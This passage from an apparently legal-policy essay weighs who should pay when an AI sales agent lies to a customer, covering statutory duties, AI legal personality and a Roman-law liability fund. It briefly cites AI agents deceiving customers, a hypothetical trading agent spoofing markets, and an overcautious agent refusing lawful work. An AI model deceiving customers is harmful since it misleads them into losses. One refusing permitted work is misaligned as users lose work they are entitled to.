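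The duty could still be valuable, because breaking it would be the kind of wrong that vicarious liability requires. If a statute made it a wrong for an AI agent to deceive a customer and held the owner liable, the shop would owe the $100,000 just as it would for a human salesman. The statute would have to define deception without relying on a human mind, for example by forbidding an agent to state as fact anything that contradicts the records in front of it.

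One objection is that the law is often unclear, and an agent may get it wrong. Peterson and Nolette's imaginary trading agent was told to obey the law but spoofed anyway because it had read an outdated copy of the law. An agent that is too cautious may also refuse lawful work whenever it finds a doubtful precedent. The best reply is to begin with clear and important prohibitions, such as the one against sellers inventing test results.

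Another objection is that developers already train their models not to deceive people, and the models sometimes do it anyway. A legal duty does not make this training more reliable. It can lead developers to spend more on the training, but only if someone with money is liable when the training fails. This proposal therefore depends on one of the other proposals.

### Legal personality

The most radical proposal is to make the AI agent a legal person that can own money, buy insurance and be sued. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The European Commission did not take up the idea, and an expert group it had appointed advised against it.

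Supporters of legal personality for AI agents argue that it does not have to include every right and duty a human has. Companies can own property but cannot vote or marry, and a legislature could give AI agents an even smaller set of rights and duties. Some scholars would treat an advanced AI system like a limited company. It would have to carry insurance to compensate its victims, and its makers would be liable only for egregious conduct. Victims would have an obvious defendant, so they would not need to work out which of several companies was to blame.

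The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper on AI raised the option of granting AI systems legal personality but did not recommend it. The Commission noted that personality might fill gaps in liability, but that developers might also use AI persons to protect themselves from claims. It doubted that current systems were advanced enough to justify the change. A legislature would also have to decide which systems qualified and how they would hold assets.

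Suppose the sales agent in the rucksack case is a legal person with $20,000 in its account. The trekking company wins its case and collects the $20,000. The shop keeps its commission, replaces the agent and owes nothing. In a 2017 article, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned that such an arrangement could become a legal black hole that absorbs human responsibility.

Supporters can reply that the law should require enough insurance to pay every likely claim. That would protect the trekking company, but a legislature could just as easily require the shop to buy the same policy. The trekking company's protection would then come from the insurance, and the agent's legal personality would only limit what the shop could owe.

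Legal personality would not settle the question of intent for an AI, just as it does not for companies. To convict an AI person of fraud or hold it liable, a court would need a rule for deciding what the AI knew, such as the functional test that Gervais and Nay propose. Once that rule exists, the court can apply it to the shop directly.

American states are unlikely to grant AI legal personality soon, since several have already ruled it out and none appears to have granted it. These laws ensure that an AI agent will not itself have to pay for harm it causes, but they do not specify who will.

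Roman law limited an owner's liability without creating a new legal person. Mukherjee and Chang describe how a slave, who had no legal personality, could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. Under the same rule for software, the shop would be fully liable for a lie it had ordered, and liable only up to a fixed sum for a lie it had not ordered. A legislature could copy this arrangement by requiring each business to set aside money for its AI agents' unauthorised acts. The size of the fund would matter far more than the legal theory behind it, since a $30,000 fund would still leave the trekking company $70,000 short.
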